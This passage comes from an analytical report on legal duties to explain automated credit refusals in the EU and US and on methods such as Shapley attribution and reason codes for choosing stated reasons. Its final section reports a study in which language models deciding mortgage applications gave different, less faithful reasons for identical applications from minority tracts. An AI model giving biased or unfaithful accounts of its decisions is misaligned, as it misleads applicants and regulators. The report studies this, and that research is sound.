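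These articles left open whether they apply to a credit bureau that only produces a score while a bank refuses credit, and how much "logic" a person can ask for. The Court of Justice of the European Union has answered both questions.

The first case, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), began when a lender refused an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

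The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the bureau could have explained the score but would have had no duty to do so. After the ruling, the duty to explain can apply to the company that has the model. By contrast, an American who is refused because of a bureau's score gets a notice stating that the bureau did not make the decision.

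In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. On February 27, 2025, the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result. The company has to explain these concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either.

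The court suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. It also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule.

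The example lender could satisfy this standard more easily than Regulation B. It could explain that it counts forty signals with equal weight, list them, and tell the applicant that they showed 18 and that 14 would have been acceptable. This would be true, and most people would understand it. Telling the applicant their count is a good start on an explanation in Europe, although it comes close to being a forbidden reason in the United States.

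Explaining a decision is harder for a bank that uses embeddings. Describing the model's tokens and layers would resemble the step-by-step description that the court rejected. "We compared the pattern of your recent transactions with those of customers who did not repay" is easy to understand, but it would be equally true of every applicant. The court asked for the principles actually applied to this person's data, which such a sentence probably does not provide.

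The biggest limitation is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee really weighs the score against other evidence and is free to depart from it, the article does not apply. The applicant can then no longer count on the right to information about the logic, but keeps the right to access their data.

### Two newer European rights

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, avoids this limitation. It applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, whether or not an employee takes part. On request, the consumer can get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal.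 When a lender turns someone down because of a credit database check, it must tell them which database it used and what categories of data it considered.

The directive also restricts the inputs. A lender must base its assessment on relevant information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and it may not use social networks as a source. The furniture shop's operating-system signal would be hard to fit into that description. Such a rule reduces the number of strange reasons that need explaining. American law does not restrict inputs in this way unless they are discriminatory.

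Member states had to apply their national versions from November 20, 2026, so courts have had almost no time to interpret the new right. The right does not cover mortgages, which have their own directive.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a broader but weaker right. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring, and pricing for life and health insurance, but not car insurance or a private landlord's choice of tenant.

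The phrase "main elements of the decision" is European law's closest equivalent to "principal reasons." Lawmakers did not define it, and no court has said whether four equal signals out of 18 would qualify. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as it often will for ordinary consumer loans. The article therefore probably matters more to job applicants and buyers of health insurance.

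Article 86 follows the Act's general application date of August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but Article 86 depends on classification rules in the chapter that would be postponed. If those rules are delayed, a person could have a right to an explanation before any system counts as high-risk.

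### Colorado

Colorado has borrowed from both traditions. Its legislature passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The governor signed the narrower replacement on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day.

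Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lending, insurance, housing, employment, education, health care and public benefits. It applies when an automated tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so a company can't avoid these requirements simply by adding an employee to the process. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the types, categories and sources of personal data that the tool used.

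The act itself does not require the company to give the person its principal reasons, but it does entitle the person to human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must not defer to the tool by default, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind its output. A company could therefore need to know its principal reasons in order to inform the reviewer, even if it never had to tell the applicant.

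The right to correct inaccurate data does not extend to predictions or scores. If a bank's software labels a salary payment as a loan, the customer can have the label fixed. But if the software records the salary correctly and still predicts default, the customer can only ask for a review.

The legislature left the content of the disclosures to the attorney general. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law published draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), that went well beyond the act. The draft required companies to state the principal reasons with specificity. If a reason rested on an inference, the company had to identify the inference and the data behind it. In one example, an employer has to disclose that it rejected a job applicant because of their socioeconomic status, which it inferred from their employment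 history and location. If a company relied on a risk score, it had to disclose the score. In another example, a landlord tells a tenant that they scored 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of property damage, based on rental history and credit score.

The draft also contained a state version of the CFPB's first circular, which, unlike the circular itself, would have been an enforceable rule. A company would have been out of compliance if it could not explain how its tool influenced a decision or used the person's data.

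Some of the draft's examples were much less demanding. In one, a school awards a smaller scholarship partly because of "financial information contained in your bank statements", wording the department offered as a model. This is no more specific than "purchasing history", and a student who read it would not know whether the problem was a low balance, an overdraft or a large deposit from a relative.

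The draft would also have exempted lenders from its strictest parts. A creditor that sent a federal adverse action notice would not have had to write a second statement of reasons, but only to add the information about the tool, its data and the person's rights. A borrower who was refused a loan would have received reasons that met the federal standard. People whom federal law has mostly left without reasons, such as rejected tenants, would have come under the more demanding disclosure rule and could have received the score and the inferences behind it.

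The department revised the draft in October and has since adopted final rules, so details of the August version may have changed. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on December 2 that the adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, which the August definition of financial services did not mention. The adopted rules also specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

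Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, so the rules' early effect will depend on that office. The General Assembly provided $46,190 and 0.4 of a staff position for the first year. Companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. The attorney general's department has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026) criticized this promise on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The Chamber wanted a binding delay of at least a year because the promise would not bind future enforcement decisions.

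### The regimes compared

Several of these laws can apply to the same refusal. In the table, "no" means only that the law in that row does not create the right.

| Law | Reasons | Data used | Logic | Correction | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Specific principal reasons | Only the factors named as reasons | No | No | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Key factors behind a credit score, if one was used | Free copy of the consumer report | No | Yes, by disputing the report | No |
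| GDPR | No list of reasons, but an explanation of how the data led to the result | Copy of the person's data | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Yes | Yes, for solely automated decisions based on contract or consent |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation of the creditworthiness assessment | Categories of data, if a credit database led to the refusal | Yes, including risks and effects | No, but the GDPR applies | Yes |
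| AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision | No | Role of the AI system | No | No |
| Colorado's act | Description of the decision; the August draft rules added principal reasons | Types, categories and sources, with access to the data on request | Role of the tool | Yes, for factual errors but not for scores | Yes, where commercially reasonable |

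## Selecting the principal reasons from a model

A lender that refuses an applicant because of a score has to decide which of the score's inputs to cite as the principal reasons. The CFPB's commentary describes two ways to do this with a scorecard. In both, the lender cites the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for that factor. The first method uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the second uses the average among all applicants.

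The two methods can disagree. Suppose a refused applicant earned 20 points for time in the job and 12 for length of residence:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the job | 20 | 30 | 10 | 34 | 14 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 18 | 6 | 30 | 18 |

The applicant's biggest problem is the job if the comparison is with people who barely passed, and the residence if it is with everyone. Either answer satisfies Regulation B.

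Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in the furniture shop's model, which adds a fixed weight for each signal. In a gradient-boosting model, an input has no fixed weight, so the lender first has to work out how much each input contributed to the applicant's score. Dividing a score, or the difference between two scores, among the inputs is called attribution.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

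The best-known method of attribution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how cooperating players should divide their gains when each player's value depends on who else is taking part. Dividing a score among a model's inputs raises the same problem, because the effect of one input can depend on the others.

Suppose a model estimates these log odds of default for four kinds of customer:

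| | Long-standing customer | New customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered in the evening | −3.0 | −2.4 |
| Ordered after midnight | −2.8 | −1.2 |

The lender refuses a new customer who ordered after midnight. The reference record is a long-standing customer who ordered in the evening, and the two scores differ by 1.8 in log odds. Starting from the reference record, changing the hour first adds 0.2, and then making the customer new adds 1.6. If the customer is made new first, that adds 0.6, and the late hour then adds 1.2. The late hour therefore contributes either 0.2 or 1.2, depending on the order of the changes. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 0.7 for the hour and 1.1 for being a new customer, adding up to the full 1.8.

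With K inputs there are many more possible orders, and the Shapley value of input k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain k. When a lender compares a refused applicant with a reference record, v(S) is the score of a record with the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference record's values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when input k also switches to the applicant's value. If the inputs switch one at a time, the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before k.

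Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that the shares add up to the whole. The proof applies only once someone has decided what v is. A lender that picks a different reference record gets a different v and different shares, which satisfy Shapley's conditions just as well. *Model explainability reexplained* (2025), from Zest AI, which sells credit models and explanations of them, goes further than the proof and calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain a machine-learning decision.

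### Baseline Shapley for notices

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a procedure for writing notices at Wells Fargo. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The lender picks a reference record that the model would accept, calculates the difference in log odds between that record and the refused applicant, and uses Shapley's formula to divide the difference among the inputs. The inputs with the largest shares become the principal reasons. The method is called baseline Shapley because inputs not yet switched to the applicant's values keep their values from one fixed record, the baseline. SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, instead averages over many records in the data.

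If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the order of the changes does not matter, and each input's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. Averaging these shares over reference applicants who barely passed gives the same result as the commentary's method of comparing the applicant's points with theirs. Baseline Shapley can therefore be seen as extending an approved method to models in which inputs interact.

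The calculation requires a score for every possible mixture of the two records, which means 2^K scores for K inputs. For 20 inputs that is about a million scores, which Nair and colleagues consider roughly the practical limit for an arbitrary model. The South American phone data has 5,500 indicators, so a lender with a model of that size would have to approximate the shares or merge its inputs into a few groups.

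The mixed records can also be impossible. Nair and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated credit card data, in which one refused applicant had four accounts at least 30 days late and two at least 60 days late. The reference record had none of either. Some of the mixed records therefore had two accounts at least 60 days late but none at least 30 days late. The training data contains no such records, so a model's scores for them may mean very little. This is one reason the researchers treat closely related inputs as a single input.

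Another applicant in the same test shows how much the explanation depends on the reference record. The simulated lender refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 25 percent, and this applicant's risk was 29.4 percent. The reference record, built from the 75th percentile of each input, had a risk of 1.6 percent. The procedure attributed 59.5 percent of the difference in risk to the age of the applicant's credit history and 31.2 percent to recent credit inquiries, which are lenders' requests to see the applicant's file.

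The two records differ by 3.24 in log odds, but the applicant missed the cutoff by only 0.22. About 93 percent of the difference the procedure explained was therefore between a borderline customer and an excellent one, which had nothing to do with the refusal. The inquiries alone accounted for 1.01, more than four times the shortfall. A short credit history may well have been the applicant's greatest weakness without being the easiest way to explain the refusal.

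### The choice of reference record

Nair and colleagues discuss several possible reference records without settling on one. They report that lenders commonly use the best or nearly best value of every input, and suggest that the median would be more reasonable. The closest record that the model would accept would show the applicant the smallest change that would have been enough for acceptance, but this record would differ for each applicant, and the position of the cutoff is itself estimated from data. A lender could also look for the closest acceptable record while changing only inputs that the applicant can influence.

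Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an application it might have approved, and to show the applicant where the application fell short. The commentary's comparison with people who barely passed also supports this choice. Their argument rules out references like the 1.6 percent record but still leaves a lender many to choose from.

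Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that the remaining choice, whom to compare the applicant with, can determine the leading reason. They trained a gradient-boosting model on simulated credit records and refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. They then compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had barely passed, first drawn at random and then chosen as the most similar to the applicant. They measured similarity by how often the model's trees sorted two people into the same final group.

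One refused applicant had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53 percent of the limit on revolving credit, which is credit such as a card that customers can draw on repeatedly. Positive contributions in the table counted against the applicant:

| | Applicant | 50 random references | 50 similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any account 30 or more days late | Yes | 54% of them | 100% of them |
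| Share of credit limit in use | 53% | 53% on average | 27% on average |
| Contribution of late payments | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of age of credit history | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference in log odds | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Both columns give reasons for the same model's decision about the same applicant, but the references differ. Against the random references, late payments are the leading reason, and they account for more than the whole difference because other factors worked in the applicant's favor. Revolving credit does not count against the applicant in this comparison, since the random references were using just as much of their limits. The similar references had all paid late too, so late payments distinguish the applicant from them much less, and revolving credit becomes the leading reason.

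Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, but the leading reason changed for 32 percent of all refused applicants in the simulation. Errors in the model mattered far less. The researchers had written the rule that generated the defaults, so they could compare the model's reasons with the reasons from that rule. With the same references, the leading reason matched for 93.2 percent of applicants. Models built with two other widely used gradient-boosting programs had the same leading reason as the original model at least 94 percent of the time. A lender that wants reliable reasons should therefore probably focus more on whom it compares applicants with than on its choice of modeling software.

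Both sets of references had barely passed, so a rule favoring records near the cutoff doesn't help a lender choose between them. The random set is closer to the commentary's comparison. Any other method has to give substantially similar results, which is hard to claim when a third of the leading reasons change, so a lender that used references similar to the applicant would be taking some legal risk. It could reasonably argue that the people most like the applicant who passed are a natural comparison. Until someone settles the question, a lender could pick whichever references produce the reasons it is more comfortable giving.

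With the random references, the age of the applicant's credit history also came second among the reasons, although the oldest account was more than 24 years old (294 months). The researchers had deliberately built the simulation so that a short history lowered risk for people who used much of their credit limit, and the model learned this pattern correctly. But a notice could give the reason as just "length of credit history", and this applicant would surely have assumed that the history was too short. To prevent such surprises, Nair and colleagues recommend building the model so that risk can move in only one direction as an input such as credit age increases.

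### Shares of a score and information about default

A factor can account for much of a score without adding much information about whether the person will repay. Sudjianto and Burakov measure that information separately. They take the log odds of default given everything in the record and subtract the log odds given everything except that factor.

In their example, people who share an applicant's other characteristics have a 10 percent risk of default, and taking the applicant's revolving credit into account raises the estimate to 20 percent. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, so revolving credit adds 0.81 units of information. The calculation doesn't compare the applicant with a passing applicant, so a lender's choice of reference record cannot affect it.

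The two measures differ most when inputs overlap. Suppose a model uses two inputs that record the same late payment. Under the first measure, each gets a share of the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. Each adds no information once the other is known, so neither matters under the second measure, even though the late payment clearly does. For the average refused applicant in the simulation, the information added by the separate factors summed to only about half of the total.

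For the applicant in the table, late payments added 2.01 units of information and revolving credit 1.05. Sudjianto and Burakov say that these figures are not reasons for an adverse action, so they should not settle which reason comes first. The law requires the stated reasons to reflect what the lender's model scored. If a model gives heavy weight to a factor that adds almost nothing to what the rest of the record shows, the factor still helped to cause the refusal, and a notice that left it out would be inaccurate. The information measure seems better suited to a regulator or a lender's own staff checking whether a factor deserves its weight.

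On 9,443 real records from home-equity borrowers, the two measures were close for the two leading factors. Late payments had an average share of 0.37 and added about 0.30 units of information, while revolving credit had a share of 0.36 and added about 0.33. These are estimates, since nobody knows the true rule behind real defaults. The two measures would probably differ much more on behavioral data. When thousands of phone indicators overlap, removing any one of them loses almost no information, so nearly every indicator could score close to zero on added information even if the model predicts well.

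### Measuring faithfulness

A faithful explanation accurately represents how the model reached its decision. Lenders need a way to test explanations for faithfulness, and researchers have proposed many. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small case in which three established tests give conflicting results for the same explanations.

They imagine a model with four factors that gives an applicant a score of 20. Taking away factor 1 lowers the score by 12, and taking away factor 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations each attach a number to every factor, and each ranks a different pair at the top:

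| Factors ranked highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity measures how far the numbers in an explanation are from the actual effects of removing each factor. The first explanation's numbers match those effects exactly. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the explanation's top two factors remain. Factors 1 and 2 do badly on this test because they produce a score of only 1 on their own. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top two factors are removed, and it is largest for factors 3 and 4. A different explanation does best on each test, so any two tests rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders.

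The numbers are invented to prove that this can happen, so they don't show how often it does. Shanklin and colleagues also cite experiments in which the choice of test changed how real explanations were judged. In one, Tomsett and colleagues found that tests of image explanations do not all measure the same kind of faithfulness.

The disagreement arises because a list of factors can mean that the decision depended on them, that they would have been enough to produce it, or that changing them would move the score by stated amounts. Shanklin and colleagues hold that no test is correct for every purpose and that a lender has to justify its choice of test by what the notice is for.

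They also show that picking the factors with the largest baseline Shapley shares is mathematically the same as picking the notice that does best on one test, a form of correlation. A lender that checked its Shapley reasons with that test would always get the best possible result, so a regulator could not use the result to judge whether the reasons were the right ones.

A practical objection to baseline Shapley is that it divides the effect of factors that act together, so a notice may omit them. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits add 4 to an applicant's log odds, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the use of credit would lower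 the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's use of credit, the applicant would not learn from the notice to check that entry.

The problem gets worse as more factors interact. If a penalty of 4 applied only when ten behaviors occurred together, each behavior would get a share of 0.4 and would probably not appear on any notice, even though changing any one of them would remove the entire penalty.

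Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose a model adds a penalty when an applicant has either of two problems, and the applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either problem. Shapley's method would at least divide the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a replacement rule, and the commentary contains no guidance on how to treat joint effects.

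### Tests of commercial tools

The CFPB's 2022 circular did not specify how creditors should check the accuracy of explanation tools. The largest public test of such tools for lending, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), is now more than three years old. It covered tools from seven technology companies, including Zest AI, as well as free software. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, ran the project with Stanford researchers.

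The researchers trained credit models on records from a large US credit bureau. The models ranged from a logistic regression with a few inputs to a gradient-boosting model with hundreds. The researchers treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10 percent as refused. Five of the companies then named four drivers of the decision for each of 3,000 refused applicants, and the researchers did the same with four versions of the free tools.

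One test was whether other people who looked the same on those four drivers were also refused. Another was whether improving each driver in turn lowered the predicted risk more than improving randomly chosen or closely correlated inputs did. Some tools did well on both tests, for both simple and complex models, while others did no better than a random choice of inputs.

All of the successful tools used SHAP and chose the inputs that had raised the applicant's risk the most. Tools that ranked SHAP values by size alone, ignoring their sign, did poorly on complex models. Such tools can list an input that strongly helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. The tools based on LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behavior around one applicant, also did poorly. Nair and colleagues had warned that LIME would not work when the refused applicant and the reference record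 are far apart, because a linear model that fits near one may be badly wrong near the other.

An industry paper, *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021), had already concluded that using a second model built to imitate a neural network to explain it produces illogical reasons that would mislead consumers. That conclusion favors a rival commercial product that the paper promotes, but the FinRegLab test results are broadly consistent with it.

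The successful tools mostly agreed about the drivers for a given applicant, and had little overlap with the unsuccessful ones. When the successful tools disagreed on complex models, it was mostly over closely related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30 days late and 60 days late. Blattner and colleagues found this agreement encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because tools that share a method and a ranking rule can make the same mistakes.

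The researchers did not know the true drivers, so they could only compare the tools with one another and with simple benchmarks. Three years later, Sudjianto and Burakov used a simulation with a known answer. Their results support the finding that Shapley-based reasons can be stable across models, but also show that these reasons are sensitive to the reference record.

Even the best tools had limited success with complex models. When the researchers improved one driver at a time, the predicted risk fell only slightly, because each input has a small weight in these models. The inputs were ordinary credit bureau data, with no shopping or phone records. The four drivers from a successful tool were better than any obvious alternative, but they could still be only a small part of the reason for the refusal.

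### Eighteen equal reasons

The example lender shows how small that part can be when nothing else goes wrong. Its model has no interactions and the lender knows every weight, so Shapley's method gives the same answer as the commentary's comparison with people who barely passed.

Applicants at the cutoff show 14 of the 40 signals, so on average each signal appears in 35 percent of them. The refused applicant shows 18. Each of those 18 signals adds 0.1 to the applicant's log odds, compared with an average of 0.035 for applicants at the cutoff, so each contributes 0.065 to the difference and together they contribute 1.17. Each of the 22 signals that the applicant does not show contributes −0.035, or −0.77 in total. The sum is 0.40, which is the amount by which the applicant missed the cutoff.

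All 18 adverse contributions are tied, so any four of them add up to 0.26, which is 22 percent of everything that counted against the applicant. The lender could also correctly say that its four reasons cover 65 percent of the 0.40 by which the application failed, but this is true of any of the 3,060 possible sets of four. Comparing the applicant with a different group would not break the tie if the 18 signals were equally common in that group. All the contributions would change by the same amount, and any four would still make up 22 percent.

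In practice, software would usually produce a ranking anyway. Suppose the lender drew 50 references at random from the people who barely passed. By chance, one signal might appear in 14 of them and another in 21, giving contributions of 0.072 and 0.058. The notice would name the four signals that were rarest in the sample. If the lender drew a new sample for every applicant, two people with identical records could receive completely different reasons, each with a calculation to support it. Slightly unequal weights would produce a more stable ranking, but the top four signals would still account for little more than a fifth of what counted against the applicant.

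## Turning model factors into words

After a lender ranks the inputs behind a refusal, it has to describe them to the applicant. A model may store an input as an abbreviation or a formula, so lenders write sentences in advance and link each input to one of them.

### Reason codes

A reason code is a number that stands for one of these prepared sentences. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes examples from the sample form in Regulation B, including "length of employment", "unable to verify income" and "no credit file". US mortgage lenders use a shorter list when they report denials under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Its nine codes are debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, incomplete application, mortgage insurance denied,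 and other.

A lender whose model has hundreds of inputs needs a table that assigns each input to a reason code. After attribution, the software looks up each input's code, combines the contributions that share a code, ranks the codes, and prints the sentences for the top few. The Wells Fargo procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examined merges related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, before it divides the score. In both procedures, someone decides in advance which inputs count as the same reason.

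Much of a factor's meaning can disappear at this step. Suppose a model marks down applicants who made more than ten purchases at discount stores in the last 90 days, and the table assigns this input to "purchasing history". The applicant is not told what kind of store counted, over what period, or whether they bought too much there or too little. Barocas and colleagues point out that principal reasons often omit the size and direction of the change that would have helped. An applicant can then guess the wrong direction, as the one with the 24-year credit history surely would have.

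### Specific or principal

The example lender's forty signals fall into four groups: shopping, device, time of activity and app use. With applicants at the cutoff again as the baseline, each signal the refused applicant shows counts 0.065 against them, and each one they do not show counts 0.035 in their favor.

| Group | Signals | Present | Against the applicant | In their favor | Net contribution |
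|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 12 | 7 | 0.455 | 0.175 | 0.28 |
| Device | 10 | 4 | 0.260 | 0.210 | 0.05 |
| Time of activity | 10 | 4 | 0.260 | 0.210 | 0.05 |
| App use | 8 | 3 | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.02 |
| Total | 40 | 18 | 1.170 | 0.770 | 0.40 |

If the lender groups the 18 tied signals, shopping is clearly the principal reason, because it accounts for 70 percent of the 0.40 by which the applicant missed the cutoff. But a heading that covers all twelve shopping signals would have to be something like "purchasing history", which the CFPB considered too vague. If the lender instead names a single signal, such as a purchase at a pawn shop, the reason is specific but trivial, since that signal makes up less than 6 percent of what counted against the applicant and the lender would have refused the applicant even without it. Neither option meets Regulation B's requirement that reasons be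 both specific and principal.

The lender could write "purchasing history" and list the seven signals underneath. This is probably the best notice it can give, because the heading identifies the main reason and the applicant can check every item. It works because there are only seven signals; a lender with 700 would have to list a few of them or none.

The 70 percent also depends on how the lender combines the signals. It is a net figure, so the five shopping signals the applicant does not show partly offset the seven they do. If the lender counts only the signals that hurt the applicant, shopping's share is 39 percent. If its software ranks each group by the largest single contribution, all four groups tie at 0.065.

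The boundaries between groups matter even more. Suppose three of the applicant's seven shopping signals record purchases made late at night. The lender could just as reasonably file these under time of activity. Shopping would then have nine signals, four of them present, and contribute 0.085. Time of activity would have 13 signals, seven of them present, and contribute 0.245, or 61 percent of the shortfall. The principal reason would change from shopping to time of activity, even though the model, the applicant and the reference are the same.

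The commentary has no rules for grouping factors, so the lender chooses the groups. Barocas and colleagues warn that anyone who decides what to disclose can use that power in their own interest. A lender that does not want to admit to scoring where people shop could spread those signals across other headings and still defend every sentence in its notices. The lender has a similar choice in how it represents a single input. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found that recording age in ranges instead of years often lowered its rank among the influences on a prediction by three to five places, with the model unchanged.

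Groups narrower than "shopping" but wider than one signal can reduce the conflict. If three of the shopping signals concern pawn shops and the applicant shows all three, "purchases at pawn shops" is a specific reason that contributes 0.195, almost half the shortfall. However, any three of the applicant's 18 signals add up to 0.195, and there are 816 such sets. The pawn shop set is a better reason than most of the others only because it describes one recognizable behavior. A lender that chose its groups after each refusal could find a presentable set for anyone, so a regulator should want to see a table of groups that the lender fixed before it scored the applicant.

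### Groups that software finds

Experts can sort behaviors into groups by hand, or software can look for behaviors that tend to occur together. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) tested both approaches in *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*. Their nine datasets included films people had watched, Facebook pages they had liked and products they had bought at a supermarket. Two were text and none concerned credit. In six of the nine, the task was to predict a person's gender or age.

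The researchers trained a logistic regression on all the individual behaviors or words in each dataset, about 190,000 in the largest. They then looked for a set of at most 32 simple rules that reproduced the model's answers. Some sets used individual behaviors, such as liking a particular page, while others used groups of behaviors, such as the share of a person's likes that went to a cluster of related pages. The researchers measured fidelity, which is how often the rules matched the model's answers for people not used to fit the rules.

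Rules based on the software's groups had higher fidelity on eight of the nine datasets, and their fidelity averaged six percentage points higher across all nine. Grouping therefore does not have to make an explanation less faithful. Few people like any one page, so a rule about a single page applies to hardly anyone, while a rule about a group of pages applies to many.

The result was less encouraging for groups that experts had made and named, which were available for only two of the datasets. The first column of figures shows the approximate fidelity of a "rule" that always gives the model's more common answer:

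| Dataset | Always the common answer | Individual behaviors | Experts' groups | Software's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes | 68% | 75.1% | 77.7% | 81.7% |
| Films watched | 72% | 75.5% | 71.5% | 78.9% |

Fidelity was about four points lower on the Facebook data and seven lower on the films with the experts' groups than with the software's. On the films, the experts' 18 categories reproduced the model no better than always giving the same answer. But the experts' groups were the ones an ordinary reader could understand. The software's groups have no names, so a person has to label each one by looking at its most important behaviors. Ramon and colleagues assumed that the labels would make sense and did not test them on readers. A lender that used such groups in its notices would add another source of error, because a group could predict well and still have a misleading name.

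Even a faithful set of rules describes the whole model, but a notice has to explain one refusal. In *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints*, Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2021) show how much these two kinds of explanation can differ. They predicted the personality traits of 6,408 people from their bank transactions, sorted into 285 spending categories. For each trait, two or three rules were enough to match the model's answer for 72 to 82 percent of people. The researchers then looked for a small set of spending measures for each person that would have changed the model's answer if those measures had been at the median.

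For neuroticism, a tendency toward unpleasant emotions, 91.1 percent of these sets of measures were unique. Two women whom the model classified as neurotic fell under the same general rule, but their measures differed. One woman's were spending on gas stations, a payment app and taxis, and the other's were average transaction size, clothing, fast food and public transport. A lender that based its notices on the general rules would give both women the same reason, which would explain neither decision well.

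The individual sets were short, averaging about two measures, so not every behavioral model behaves like the example lender's. The sets may be short partly because spending categories such as "taxis" already group many companies. But these models predicted personality only slightly better than chance, and the sets grew longer as the model's score became more extreme. An applicant far from a lender's cutoff would probably need a longer list than one who narrowly missed it.

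### Reasons from a language model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can decide an application and list the reasons without a table of codes. With a scorecard or a gradient-boosting model, the lender calculates the reasons from the model that produced the score. A language model generates its list of reasons as more text, and the list may not match what led to the decision.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on home loan applications from 2023 that real lenders had denied in five US states. Each application came from a census tract (a small statistical area) with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers made a second version of each by replacing the tract's details with those of a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. In each of the resulting 8,373 pairs,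 the applicant's income, debts and loan were identical.

The researchers asked each model to approve or deny the application and, if it denied it, to choose from the nine mortgage codes. They compared the reasons only for pairs in which the model had denied both versions. Three of the models denied the minority tract versions clearly more often. The fourth, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at almost the same rate, and its largest significant gap was 49.8 against 47.5 percent. An audit of its decisions alone would have found little wrong, but it gave the minority tract versions more reasons and was much more likely to choose "other". The table shows some of the largest gaps:

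| Model and tracts | Measure | Minority tract version | White tract version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Hispanic, New York | Reasons per denial | 3.47 | 2.56 |
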